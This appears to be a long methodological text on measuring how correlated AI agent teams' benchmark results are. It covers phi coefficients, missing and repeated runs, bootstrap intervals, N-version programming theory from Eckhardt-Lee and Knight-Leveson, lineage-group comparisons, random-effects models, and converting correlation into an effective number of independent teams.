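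Benchmarks that teams almost completely solve, or almost completely fail, cause a worse problem. Two agents that each solve 19 of 20 challenges and miss the same one have a phi of 1. If they miss different ones, phi is −0.05. The estimate therefore depends on a single challenge, as it did for the leading agents in AI vs. Humans. If a team solves everything, its column doesn't vary and phi is undefined. Klein and colleagues show that kappa is 0 when exactly one of two teams has a perfect score, however the other performed.

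A large enough test can reveal correlation even when failures are rare. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write programs to a single specification for a missile-defence system, then ran the 48 that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. The average program failed on only 387 inputs, but two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A test of 500 inputs would have produced an average of about 0.2 failures per program, leaving almost none to correlate.

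### Missing runs

Agents sometimes crash, run out of time or lose their connection. Mustahsan and colleagues scored such runs as wrong answers, which makes sense if the aim is to predict how an agent will perform in use. But this scoring can make the estimated correlation too high or too low, depending on whether the teams lost runs on the same tasks.

Suppose 10 percent of the runs in the eight-team example had crashed at random and the evaluator had scored them as failures. The expected correlation would fall from 0.58 to about 0.47, because random crashes make the teams look less alike. If a server fault had instead stopped all eight teams on the same 10 percent of tasks, the correlation would rise to about 0.62. Palisade's harness fault at Cyber Apocalypse was a shared failure of this kind.

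The evaluator should therefore leave a cell blank when the run didn't finish for reasons unrelated to the agent. Dropping every task with a blank cell is tempting but risky, because long tasks crash more often and the remaining ones may be unusually easy. The beta-binomial model can take a different number of teams for each task. For the analysis of variance, *Internal Consistency Does Not Validate an LLM-Assisted Nutrition Pipeline*, an audit of AI-processed meal records, gives a replacement for *k*:

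k₀ = (N − Σkᵢ² / N) / (n − 1)

Here kᵢ is the number of results for task *i*, *N* is the total number of results, and *n* is the number of tasks. If five of the 50 tasks had results from only four teams, k₀ would be about 7.6.

Evaluators often can't tell why a run failed. Zhang and Martinez had a similar problem with judgments their software couldn't read. They recalculated error rates with the unreadable judgments counted as positive, counted as negative, and excluded, and the rates changed by at most 0.061. Evaluators can do the same with doubtful runs and report the range.

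### Run-to-run noise

The randomness in a model's output lowers the correlation between teams, so even two teams with identical systems will have a phi below 1. To judge how alike two agents are, the evaluator needs to know how well each agent's results correlate between repeat runs.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the correlation between runs of the same agent by running agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. On the easiest of its three levels, the intraclass correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o with search and 0.77 for GPT-5 with search. On the hardest level, it was 0.30 and 0.63. If two teams both entered the same GPT-4o agent for the hardest questions, their results would therefore show a correlation of about 0.30, and an evaluator might well take the teams for nearly independent.

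A standard correction divides the correlation between two agents by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the agents' correlations with their own repeat runs. We can't apply it to OpenHands and Tools Claude using the totals above, because they include only one result per bug for each agent. If both agents had a repeat correlation of 0.75, their phi of 0.60 would correspond to an underlying correlation of 0.80. If both had a repeat correlation of 0.60, the underlying correlation would be 1.

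The uncorrected correlation describes the single runs in the table, so it is the right one for calculating the uncertainty of the teams' average score. The corrected correlation shows whether the systems have the same strengths and weaknesses, which matters more when the evaluator is deciding whether to pay for another team.

The simplest way to collect the data is to give each run its own column. The average phi between columns of the same team is then the repeat correlation, and the average phi between columns of different teams is the correlation between teams. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks, and 32 or more for complex reasoning. Repeating long agentic tasks that many times is expensive. Running every task twice gives a rougher estimate, about as precise as phi for any other pair of columns.

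### Confidence intervals, and the teams that didn't enter

The 50 tasks are a sample of those the evaluator could have set, and a different 50 would have given a different correlation. Resampling, also called bootstrapping, estimates how much it would vary. The evaluator draws 50 rows at random from the solve table, putting each row back after drawing it and keeping all eight teams' results in the row together. The evaluator then recalculates ρ, repeats the procedure a thousand times or more, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. A large-sample approximation to this procedure gives a range of 0.46 to 0.70 for the eight-team table.

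The method works poorly for small or nearly saturated benchmarks. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) tested this basic interval on proportions and found it among the least accurate. In a 20-challenge contest where two agents miss the same single challenge, about 36 percent of the resamples leave that challenge out, and phi is undefined in those resamples.

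Anglin addresses this by adding a few artificial observations before resampling. If the evaluator adds one to each of the four cells, phi falls from 1 to 0.62 for two agents that failed only the same challenge, and rises from −0.05 to 0.24 for two agents that each failed one different challenge. Anglin tested the idea on measures other than phi, so these figures mainly show how little the 20 challenges can establish.

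Tasks can also be related. The bugs in SWE-bench come from 12 Python repositories, and an agent that misunderstands one repository may fail many of its bugs. Resampling individual bugs will then make the interval too narrow. For grouped data, Anglin recommends methods that take the groups into account, such as drawing repositories first and then bugs within them. With only 12 repositories, the interval will still be rough.

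None of this covers the uncertainty about which teams took part, because every resample contains the same eight. Suppose the eight consist of two lineage groups of four, with a correlation of 0.80 between teams in the same group and 0.42 between teams in different groups. The average over all 28 pairs is 0.58, the same as in the example. If all eight teams had come from one group, the average would have been 0.80, and if they had come from eight different groups no more alike than these two, it would have been 0.42. Both figures lie outside the interval of 0.46 to 0.70, even though the tasks are the same.

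The teams should not be resampled as well, because drawing eight teams with replacement usually picks some team twice, and a team correlates perfectly with its own copy. On average, this would raise the estimate for the example from 0.58 to 0.63. The same problem occurred in the meal-record audit, which resampled people who had recorded the same meals. The duplicates raised the coefficient so much that the original estimate fell outside its own confidence interval.

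Mondal and colleagues (2025) treat the raters as a random sample from a larger population, which does allow for this uncertainty but widens the interval. With a true correlation of 0.7, none of the methods they simulated gave an interval narrower than 0.2 once the raters' general levels varied as much as the random error. Contest entrants also fit the assumption of random sampling poorly, since they volunteer or are invited.

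A more modest option is to leave out each lineage group in turn, recalculate, and report the highest and lowest values alongside the interval for tasks. This shows how much the estimate depends on any one group, though it can't represent kinds of team that never entered.

### How many tasks are enough

A margin of error of about 0.1 either way seems reasonable for a usable estimate. A 2024 review by Mondal and colleagues gives a formula for the number of tasks this requires, which is about 63 for eight teams correlated at 0.58 and about 160 for a pair correlated at 0.60. The formula assumes normally distributed measurements, so it gives too few tasks for a solve table, which holds only 0s and 1s. The table below gives approximate large-sample figures that allow for this.

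| What the evaluator wants to estimate | Tasks needed for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Average correlation of eight teams, results as in the example | about 75 |
| Phi of 0.60 for two teams that each solve half the tasks | about 250 |
| Phi of 0.60 for two teams that each solve 95 percent | about 1,350 |

Klein and colleagues reached a similar view from simulations in which the intervals for kappa were still about 0.2 wide at 400 tasks. A pair needs many more tasks than a group because it yields only one comparison per task. However, each added team helps less than the one before, and adding teams can't replace adding tasks. When Mondal and colleagues planned for a correlation of 0.7 and the same margin of 0.1, two raters needed about 100 subjects, three about 67 and six about 48.

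Estimates from very small tables also tend to be too low. In a simulation with four measurements per subject, *Generalized reliability based on distances* found this bias with 10 subjects when the true correlation was 0.2 or 0.5, but no noticeable bias with 40 subjects.

By these standards, the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified are enough to compare two agents of middling strength, and the margin for OpenHands and Tools Claude is about 0.07. A contest with 20 challenges is far too small. Even if both teams solved half the challenges, a phi of 0.60 would have a margin of about 0.35, so the teams could be anything from weakly similar to nearly identical. An organiser who can run only a few dozen tasks should choose ones that about half the teams are likely to solve, and estimate one average correlation for the whole group rather than a separate one for each pair.

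## Separating shared methods from shared task difficulty

A high raw correlation between two teams' results can come from a shared method, but unrelated teams can also produce one when some tasks are much easier than others. In the first section, Teams A and B had a phi of 0.67. Both solved 52 of the 100 tasks, both failed 32, and each solved 8 that the other missed. Suppose that every team solves 50 of the tasks and has a 20 percent chance on each of the other 50. Two unrelated teams would then produce the same counts on average. Both would solve the 50 easy tasks and 2 of the hard ones, each would solve 8 hard tasks that the other missed, and both would fail the remaining 32.

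Now suppose that all 100 tasks are equally hard, with a 60 percent chance of success on each, and that B reuses so much of A's method that it simply gets A's result on two thirds of them. The expected numbers in the four cells are the same as before.

The evaluator still needs to know which explanation is right, because it determines how many more tasks another team could solve. A third team with its own method would solve about 6 of the 32 remaining tasks if the tasks differ in difficulty, but about 19 if B copied A.

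### Correlation without sharing

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago when they tried to make programs more reliable through N-version programming. Several programmers write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. This works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Here, each program corresponds to a team and each test input to a task.

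Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when such programs would fail independently. Let θ be the probability that a team drawn at random from some population solves a particular task. (Eckhardt and Lee used the probability of failure, which leads to the same result.) If two teams work independently, both solve that task with probability θ². Across all tasks, the probability that both succeed is the mean of θ². A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so

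P(both solve) = p² + Var(θ)

where *p* is the average success rate. Independent results would give p², so the excess is Var(θ). Dividing it by p(1 − p) gives the correlation:

ρ = Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)]

If half the tasks have a θ of 1 and half have a θ of 0.2, the variance of θ is 0.16 and p(1 − p) is 0.24. Dividing the variance by p(1 − p) gives the 0.67 for Teams A and B.

Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if the probability of failure, θ, is the same for every task that can come up. The average difficulty doesn't matter. A hundred tasks that each have a 5 percent chance of success produce no correlation between unrelated teams, while a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a strong one. The same two teams may therefore look closely related on one benchmark and unrelated on another, so comparing raw correlations across benchmarks makes little sense.

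The eight-team table in the previous section had a raw correlation of 0.58, which requires a Var(θ) of about 0.145. The beta-binomial model that fitted the table well is Eckhardt and Lee's model with a beta distribution for θ. Eight teams with nothing in common could have produced that table, so the good fit is not evidence of sharing.

θ describes a population of teams, and "independent" refers only to how the teams are drawn from it. If every team in the population uses Claude Code, a task that Claude Code handles badly has a low θ, and the statistical model treats it as a hard task.

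### Teams that use different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams from different populations, such as programmers who must use different languages. Each task then has two solve probabilities, θ_A for teams that use method A and θ_B for teams that use method B. For one team of each kind,

P(both solve) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance between two teams' results can be negative. Suppose method A solves half the tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, while method B has these probabilities reversed. Each solves 60 percent overall. Two teams that both use A will, on average, solve 45 percent of the same tasks, but a team that uses A and a team that uses B will both solve only 27 percent, compared with 36 percent if their results were independent. They will both fail on 7 percent, compared with 16 percent under independence. Such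 a pair is therefore better than two independent teams for finding out whether any team can do a task.

Negative correlation seems to be rare in practice, but it does occur. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared programs from 14 language models with programs that people had submitted to an online programming site years earlier. For one of the three problems, they looked at pools of programs that failed on an average of one input in 10,000. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together 10,000 times less often than a single program. The actual factor was 168 for two human programs, 3,345 for two AI programs, and 6,342 for one of each. In some other pools for the same problem, mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if failures were independent. These factors come from very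 few failures, so their ranking is more informative than their exact values.

For any two methods A and B, the covariance between θ_A and θ_B is at most the average of their variances. It falls below that average by half the variance of θ_A − θ_B, so the gap grows as the methods differ more in which tasks are hard for them. An evaluator can therefore detect method effects by checking whether teams with the same method agree more than teams with different ones.

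Littlewood and Miller also found the best way to divide design choices among versions for certain systems that need only one version to work. They found no simple rule for systems that need two out of three. Showing that AI can do a task resembles the first case, since one success is enough.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how much θ varies. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each finished program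 had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

The 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the number of inputs with shared failures expected if programs failed independently at 127.

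Having programs written at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, we would expect about 0.3 shared failures given their failure rates.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where it made the second fail. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts had been hardest.

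All this fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, though it doesn't prove that difficulty accounts for the whole excess. The students also shared a specification, a programming language and a supplied function for comparing numbers. The mistake with cosines mattered partly because that function had limited precision.

The result started a long dispute with supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. They objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed no rigorous development process and that the testing was inadequate. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs in which the developers removed 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of which was identical.

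In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted faults but never tested whether the programs failed together more often than chance would predict. In their own experiment, many of the faults that caused shared failures had looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in that study.

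The reply is convincing on whether failures were independent. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini called the independence assumption untenable and said the actual degree of dependence was hard to assess. The critics may still have been right that better development reduces the problem. Almeida and colleagues cite later work by Cai and colleagues in which better training and more stable specifications greatly reduced the number of shared failures.

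The argument about faults also applies to solve tables. A 0 in both teams' columns means both failed the task, whether or not they failed for the same reason.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron and colleagues used the same specification for the coding-agent experiment described in the previous section. Their programs also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Twenty-one of the 48 programs failed at least once, giving 210 pairs whose failures can be compared. Some pairs came from a single agent, such as Claude Code, and others from two different agents.

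| Pairs of programs | Number | Failed on exactly the same inputs | Zero or negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 52 | 34 (65%) | 6 (12%) |
| Different agents | 158 | 87 (55%) | 50 (32%) |

Each agent ran its own set of models, so pairs from different agents differed in both scaffold and model. More than half of these pairs still failed on exactly the same inputs. Sharing an agent seems to have increased the similarity, but most of it was present even in pairs that did not share one.

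Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to how programs decided whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them, so these programs sometimes gave the wrong answer. This shortcut may reflect task difficulty, if any programmer would find it tempting, or shared method, if the models learned it from the same training data. Comparing agents can't distinguish these explanations if all their models learned from much the same code.

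### Comparing pairs within and across lineage groups

An evaluator who has recorded lineage groups can make the same comparison for a set of teams. Let ρ_within be the average correlation between teams in the same group, and ρ_across the average between teams in different groups. If teams in different groups share only the tasks, ρ_across is the correlation due to difficulty. Now suppose that two teams in the same group get the same result by copying with probability *c*, and otherwise succeed or fail independently, given the task's difficulty. Their correlation is then ρ_across + c(1 − ρ_across). Solving for *c* gives the conditional correlation:

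c = (ρ_within − ρ_across) / (1 − ρ_across)

For example, if results correlate at 0.70 between teams in the same group and at 0.45 between teams in different groups, the conditional correlation is (0.70 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.45, which matches the cross-group figure only by coincidence. After allowing for difficulty, two teams in the same group agree about as much as if one had copied the other's result on 45 percent of the tasks.

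In the previous section's hypothetical example, the eight teams formed two groups of four, with correlations of 0.80 within groups and 0.42 across them, which gives a conditional correlation of 0.66. If the correlation had been 0.58 for every pair, the conditional correlation would have been zero. The average over all pairs is 0.58 in both cases, so the evaluator can't tell them apart without knowing which teams are in which group.

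Three things can distort the comparison:

- **Hidden sharing.** If teams in different groups also have something in common, such as a test harness, ρ_across is too high and the conditional correlation comes out too low. A shared base model is an exception when the evaluator wants to know what one named model can do, because its weaknesses then belong with the difficulty of the tasks.
- **Unequal strength.** If one group is much stronger than another, the cap on phi lowers the correlation of pairs from different groups, even if their methods are equally similar. The evaluator should compare pairs with similar success rates, or use a model that includes each team's strength.
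- **Few informative tasks.** When every team solves a task or every team fails it, pairs within groups and pairs across groups agree on it equally. In the eight-team table, this leaves 26 of the 50 tasks to reveal any effect of the groups.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, show how large the effect of model strength can be. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems and measured how many standard deviations above chance each pair of programs' shared failures were. The average was 2.04. It was only 0.36 higher for two programs by the same model than for programs by different models, and 0.03 higher for programs written with the same type of prompt than for those written with different types. The average for pairs of different models ranged from 0.80 for the least similar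 pair to 2.40 for one pair of weak models. The measure assumes that all tests of a problem are equally hard, so part of the 2.04 reflects differences in difficulty between tests. This affects the comparison between same-model and different-model pairs less, because all the programs for a problem faced the same tests.

To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator can resample tasks as before, recalculating the conditional correlation each time. To test for a group effect, the evaluator can also divide the teams into groups of the same sizes in every possible way and count how often the gap between ρ_within and ρ_across is at least as large as it is under the actual grouping. Eight teams can form two groups of four in 35 ways, so even the largest possible gap would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. Six teams can form two groups of three in only 10 ways, which raises that minimum to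 10 percent. An evaluator who wants clear evidence of a group effect therefore needs about eight teams, however many tasks there are.

### Repeat runs as an upper reference

The repeat correlation is roughly the highest that two teams with similar systems could reach, because two runs by the same team differ only by chance. The evaluator can compare it with the other two averages, as in this example, where the 0.80 figure is invented.

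| Pairs of columns | What they have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one team | Difficulty and the whole system | 0.80 |
| Two teams in one group | Difficulty and part of the system | 0.70 |
| Two teams in different groups | Difficulty | 0.45 |

The correlation between teams in the same group is 0.25 above the cross-group figure, and the correlation between repeat runs is 0.35 above it. By this measure, being in the same group produces about 71 percent of the extra similarity that using an identical system does. If the repeat correlation had been 0.70, the second team would have added no more variety than running the first team's system again, and the rerun would probably have been cheaper.

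The reference has to come from the same tasks and the same kind of agent. Zhang and Martinez found correlations between repeated judgments that ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt, so a correlation measured for one team could be badly wrong for the others. Ron and colleagues found identical failures in 65 percent of same-agent pairs, but they ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, so we can't tell from their data whether repeat runs would give a similar figure.

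### Shuffling results within difficulty bands

Evaluators with a measure of task difficulty can use it without relying on groups. They sort the tasks into bands of similar difficulty, then shuffle each team's results separately within each band. This preserves how many tasks each team solved in every band but breaks any other link between teams. They recalculate the average correlation between teams, repeat this a few thousand times, and compare the shuffled correlations with the real one. The average across shuffles shows how much correlation the bands can explain.

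Suppose the evaluator knows which 50 tasks are easy for Teams A and B. If difficulty fully explains the correlation between their results, shuffling within the easy and hard bands leaves the expected correlation at 0.67. If the tasks are all equally hard and B copied A, the bands don't predict success, and shuffling reduces the correlation to about zero.

In practice, difficulty still varies within each band. In a band where solve probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, unrelated teams' results will correlate at about 0.11. Shuffling removes this correlation too, so the estimated effect of shared methods tends to include some correlation that comes from difficulty. Finer bands reduce the problem but leave fewer tasks to shuffle in each. Nogueira and colleagues made a rough division of this kind by analysing ordinary test inputs and edge cases separately. They found significantly more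 shared failures than chance would predict in 66 percent of pairs on ordinary inputs and 72 percent on edge cases. They acknowledge that difficulty may still vary within each category.

Sorting tasks into difficulty bands by how many teams solved them can hide the effect of a shared method, because the number of solves already includes that effect. If five of eight teams have the same blind spot, the tasks it affects will have few solves and end up in the hard band. With the eight-team table, giving each number of solves its own band would produce a shuffled correlation of about 0.62, higher than the real 0.58. The evaluator would conclude that difficulty explained all of the correlation, even if the teams had copied from each other extensively.

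A better option is to estimate difficulty for each lineage group from the results of teams outside that group. Human ratings or solve rates avoid the circularity altogether. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used human disagreement to form the bands, and shuffling reduced the average correlation among nine AI judges from 0.39 to 0.06.

### A model with a task-by-scaffold term

Statistical models can estimate difficulty, team strength and shared methods together. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, predict the log-odds of success from a person's ability and a question's difficulty. A basic version assumes that once these are known, the results are independent, so it has no place for a shared blind spot. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use an extended model with terms for the task, the model, the scaffold and each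 pairing of these. For teams that all use one base model, a suitable version is

log-odds of success = constant + task + team + scaffold + (task × scaffold)

The task term captures how hard a task is for all teams, and the team and scaffold terms capture overall strength. The task-by-scaffold term captures tasks that a particular scaffold makes unusually easy or hard, so it represents what teams with that scaffold have in common. Lineage groups can replace scaffolds when teams share a prompt recipe or technique. The model treats each set of terms as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely each set varies. It is called a crossed random-effects model because the same tasks appear under several scaffolds.

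On the log-odds scale, the random variation left in a single result has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The conditional correlation between two teams with the same scaffold is therefore

V_ts / (V_ts + 3.29)

where V_ts is the variance of the task-by-scaffold term. If the task variance is 4.9 and V_ts is 2.7, teams with the same scaffold correlate at 0.70, teams with different scaffolds at 0.45, and the conditional correlation is again about 0.45.

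These correlations describe an underlying tendency to succeed, and correlations calculated from columns of 0s and 1s are lower. If teams solve about half the tasks, this example would give phi coefficients of roughly 0.5 and 0.3, and a conditional correlation a little under 0.3. Evaluators have to report which scale a figure uses and shouldn't mix the two in one calculation.

The statistical model handles missing runs and teams of unequal strength well, but it needs enough scaffolds. Each of the nine agent benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed had only two or three, too few to estimate every scaffold-related variance precisely, so they also pooled the benchmarks, for a total of 13 scaffolds and 54 models. Some tasks must also be run under more than one scaffold. Without this overlap, prior assumptions can still make the software return an estimate, but Hardy and colleagues warn that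 they can't replace the missing evidence.

Evaluators who don't trust the lineage groups could estimate from the data which teams are linked. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan do this for AI judges in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, using statistical models that include either a direct link between each pair of judges or hidden factors that affect several judges at once. Eight teams would have 28 possible links, which is a lot to estimate from 50 tasks.

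### When every team uses the same scaffold

If all the teams use one scaffold, none of these methods can separate difficulty from shared method, because there are no pairs from different groups to compare. In the random-effects model, the task term and the task-by-scaffold term always appear together, so we can estimate only their sum. Variances of 4.9 and 2.7 would fit the data exactly as well as 7.6 and 0, or 0 and 7.6.

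Suppose teams with the same scaffold correlate at 0.70. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, those differences may account for the whole 0.70, in which case the correlation conditional on task difficulty is zero. If other scaffolds would show no common pattern of difficulty, the conditional correlation is 0.70. Every value in between fits the results equally well. More tasks, more teams with the same scaffold or more repeat runs would help estimate the 0.70 more precisely, but they wouldn't narrow the range from 0 to 0.70 for the conditional correlation.

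The problem also arises when several scaffolds share a weakness. Palisade's harness fault at Cyber Apocalypse affected all three of its designs, so comparing the designs would have made the affected challenges look difficult.

This is a particular concern for tasks that no team solved. Tasks with the same result for every team don't contribute to the gap between pairs within groups and pairs across groups, so the conditional correlation comes from the tasks on which teams differed. If we apply it to a task that no team solved, like the twentieth challenge in AI vs. Humans, we assume that shared methods matter about as much there as on the tasks where teams differed, and we can't test that assumption with the solve table.

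### What outside information can add

Difficulty ratings from people, or the share of people who solved each task, don't depend on the AI teams' results. If the teams' shared failures are mostly on tasks that people also found hard, difficulty is a plausible explanation. If all the teams fail a task that most people find easy, the evaluator should look for a shared fault.

But tasks that are hard for people aren't always hard for AI. On one problem, Almeida and colleagues found 3,725 test inputs, out of 5,000, on which human-written programs failed about 43 percent of the time and programs from commercial models failed about 2.5 percent of the time. On another, programs from commercial models failed 98 of the 99 tests more than a fifth of the time, while most tests caused human-written programs only moderate trouble. The researchers suggest that the models may have missed requirements such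 as the exact output format. Human ratings of difficulty would have been a poor guide to what was hard for AI on either problem. So when such ratings explain only a small part of the correlation between AI teams, the rest may still come from difficulty that affects AI and not people.

Results from another scaffold are more useful, as long as they come from the same tasks and, if the question is about one model, the same model. A single success on a task that every original team failed proves that those teams missed something. For example, CAI solved tasks at Cyber Apocalypse that Palisade's agents failed. Another failure is weaker evidence, because the new scaffold may have the same fault as the old ones.

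For well-known benchmarks, the evaluator may be able to use published results instead of running anything new. The three tools in the previous section that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had quite different designs, and their results on SWE-bench Verified correlated at 0.56 on average. If several close variants of OpenHands, using the same model on the same bugs, correlated at 0.70, then taking 0.56 as the cross-group figure would give a conditional correlation of (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.32. This estimate is rough because three tools are a small sample of possible designs. The evaluator would also have to check that the success rates are similar and, if the new results came from single attempts, that the published ones did too.

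Reading the failed attempts sometimes reveals a shared cause that isn't visible in a solve table. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 partly correct programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most came from the same mistake, relying on overall quantities such as the size of a grid when the answer depended on its layout. Those programs would have looked fairly independent in a solve table. An evaluator with limited time should start with the tasks that every team failed, because comparing groups gives no information about those tasks.

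## Converting the correlation into an effective number of teams

Five members of one household give a pollster less information than five strangers do, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* gave the standard correction, called the design effect. The same correction works for teams if we treat each task as a household and the teams' results on it as the members' answers.

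The design effect is the same quantity as the variance ratio, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, which came to 5.07 for the eight-team table. If each of *k* results has variance σ², their total has variance kσ² times this factor. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = (σ² / k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

An average over *n* independent teams would have variance σ²/n, so the correlated teams are as informative as

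n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The eight teams therefore count as 8 / 5.07, or about 1.6. Ten teams count as three when ρ is about 0.26.

The formula doesn't require every pair to be equally correlated. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply it to repeated answers from one model and show that it is still exact when it uses the average correlation over all pairs, as long as every result has the same chance of success. Kish et al. (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, wrote "roh" instead of "rho" to remind readers that their figure was an average.

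As *k* grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ from below. With a correlation of 0.1, the ceiling is ten, and a thousand teams would count as 9.9. With the correlation of 0.58 from the eight-team table, the ceiling is 1.7, which those teams had nearly reached. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reports similar limits for estimates from dependent sources in general.

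The effective number measures the precision of an average over teams. If half of all possible teams would solve a task, the share of 12 independent teams that solves it has a standard error of 14 percentage points. If the 12 teams are equivalent to only 3.8 independent ones, the standard error is 26 points. The formula can't detect an error that affects every team, such as Palisade's harness fault. The best score among the teams needs a different calculation, which the next section covers.

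### Lineage groups of different sizes

Teams usually come in lineage groups of different sizes, with a conditional correlation of ρ inside each group. Assume for now that teams in different groups are unrelated once task difficulty is taken into account. A group of *m* teams then adds m[1 + (m − 1)ρ] to the variance of the total, in units of one team's variance. If every team gets equal weight, the effective number is

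n_eff = k² / Σ m[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where the sum runs over the groups. Here is the calculation for 12 teams in groups of 8, 2, 1 and 1, with a conditional correlation of 0.45.

| Group | m[1 + (m − 1)ρ] | m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] |
|---|---|---|
| Eight teams | 33.2 | 1.93 |
| Two teams | 2.9 | 1.38 |
| One team | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| One team | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **38.1** | **5.31** |

Dividing 144 by 38.1 gives about 3.8 effective teams.

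The right-hand column shows what each group is worth on its own. The group of eight is worth 1.93 independent teams, or 36 percent of the total, but a plain average gives it 67 percent of the weight. Weighting each group by its worth, and splitting the weight equally among its members, gives the most precise average possible. The effective number is then the total of that column:

n_eff = Σ m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

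or about 5.3. These weights are a special case of the rule that Clemen and Winkler (1986) use to combine forecasts, which derives the weights from the inverse of the covariance matrix. Yu and colleagues note that equal weights are best exactly when every row of that matrix has the same sum. Groups of equal size meet this condition. If the same 12 teams had formed four groups of three, both formulas would give 6.3.

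An evaluator who doesn't trust the estimate of ρ enough to base weights on it can average the teams within each group and then average the four group results. This gives 4.9 effective teams, which is most of the available gain. Picking one team from each group in advance and ignoring the other eight would give 4.0, still slightly better than the plain average of all 12.

If the group of eight is stronger than the others, weighting changes what the average describes. The plain average describes the field that entered, while the weighted average describes a field in which that group is less common. The 5.3 applies only if all the groups have the same expected success rate, so both averages are worth reporting.

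When group sizes vary, putting their average into Kish's formula overstates the effective number of teams. Here the average is three teams per group, which would give a design effect of 1.9 and count the 12 teams as 6.3, far above the correct 3.8 for a plain average. Lynn and Gabler, writing in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2005), explain that when all observations have equal weight, the average group size should be multiplied by one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the group sizes. Here that gives 5.8. In Norway's sample in the European Social Survey, clusters averaged about 19 people, but the correct figure for the formula was about 44.

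The assumption that different groups are unrelated is also worth checking. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 climate models, some of which shared code. After they removed the error pattern common to all the models, nine pairs were still significantly correlated, and each pair came from the same research centre or shared code. But dropping six of these related models changed the effective number by less than 10 percent. Most of the dependence came from weaker similarities across the whole collection, which a record of shared code would not have shown.

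AI teams could have similar links, for example through shared prompting habits. If teams in different groups had a conditional correlation of 0.10 instead of zero, the plain average of the 12 teams would count as 3.2 effective teams instead of 3.8, and the best weighted average as 3.8 instead of 5.3. The weighted average falls more because it depends heavily on the small groups being separate.

These formulas use correlations between columns of 0s and 1s. If the 0.45 was estimated on the log-odds scale of a random-effects model, the correlation to use would be a little under 0.3, and the plain average would count as about 5 effective teams.

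### Why the raw correlation gives 1.7

An evaluator who ignores the groups and puts the average raw correlation into the simple formula gets a much smaller effective number of teams. Suppose, as in the previous section's example, that the raw correlation is 0.70 between teams in the same group and 0.45 between teams in different groups. The 12 teams make 66 pairs, 29 of them within a group, so the average is about 0.56. The formula gives 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.56), or about 1.7.

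If all 12 teams had been unrelated, their raw correlation would still have been 0.45 because of task difficulty, and the formula would have given an effective number of 2.0. Sharing reduced that number by only 0.3, so the result doesn't mean that the 12 teams were equivalent to fewer than two independent teams.

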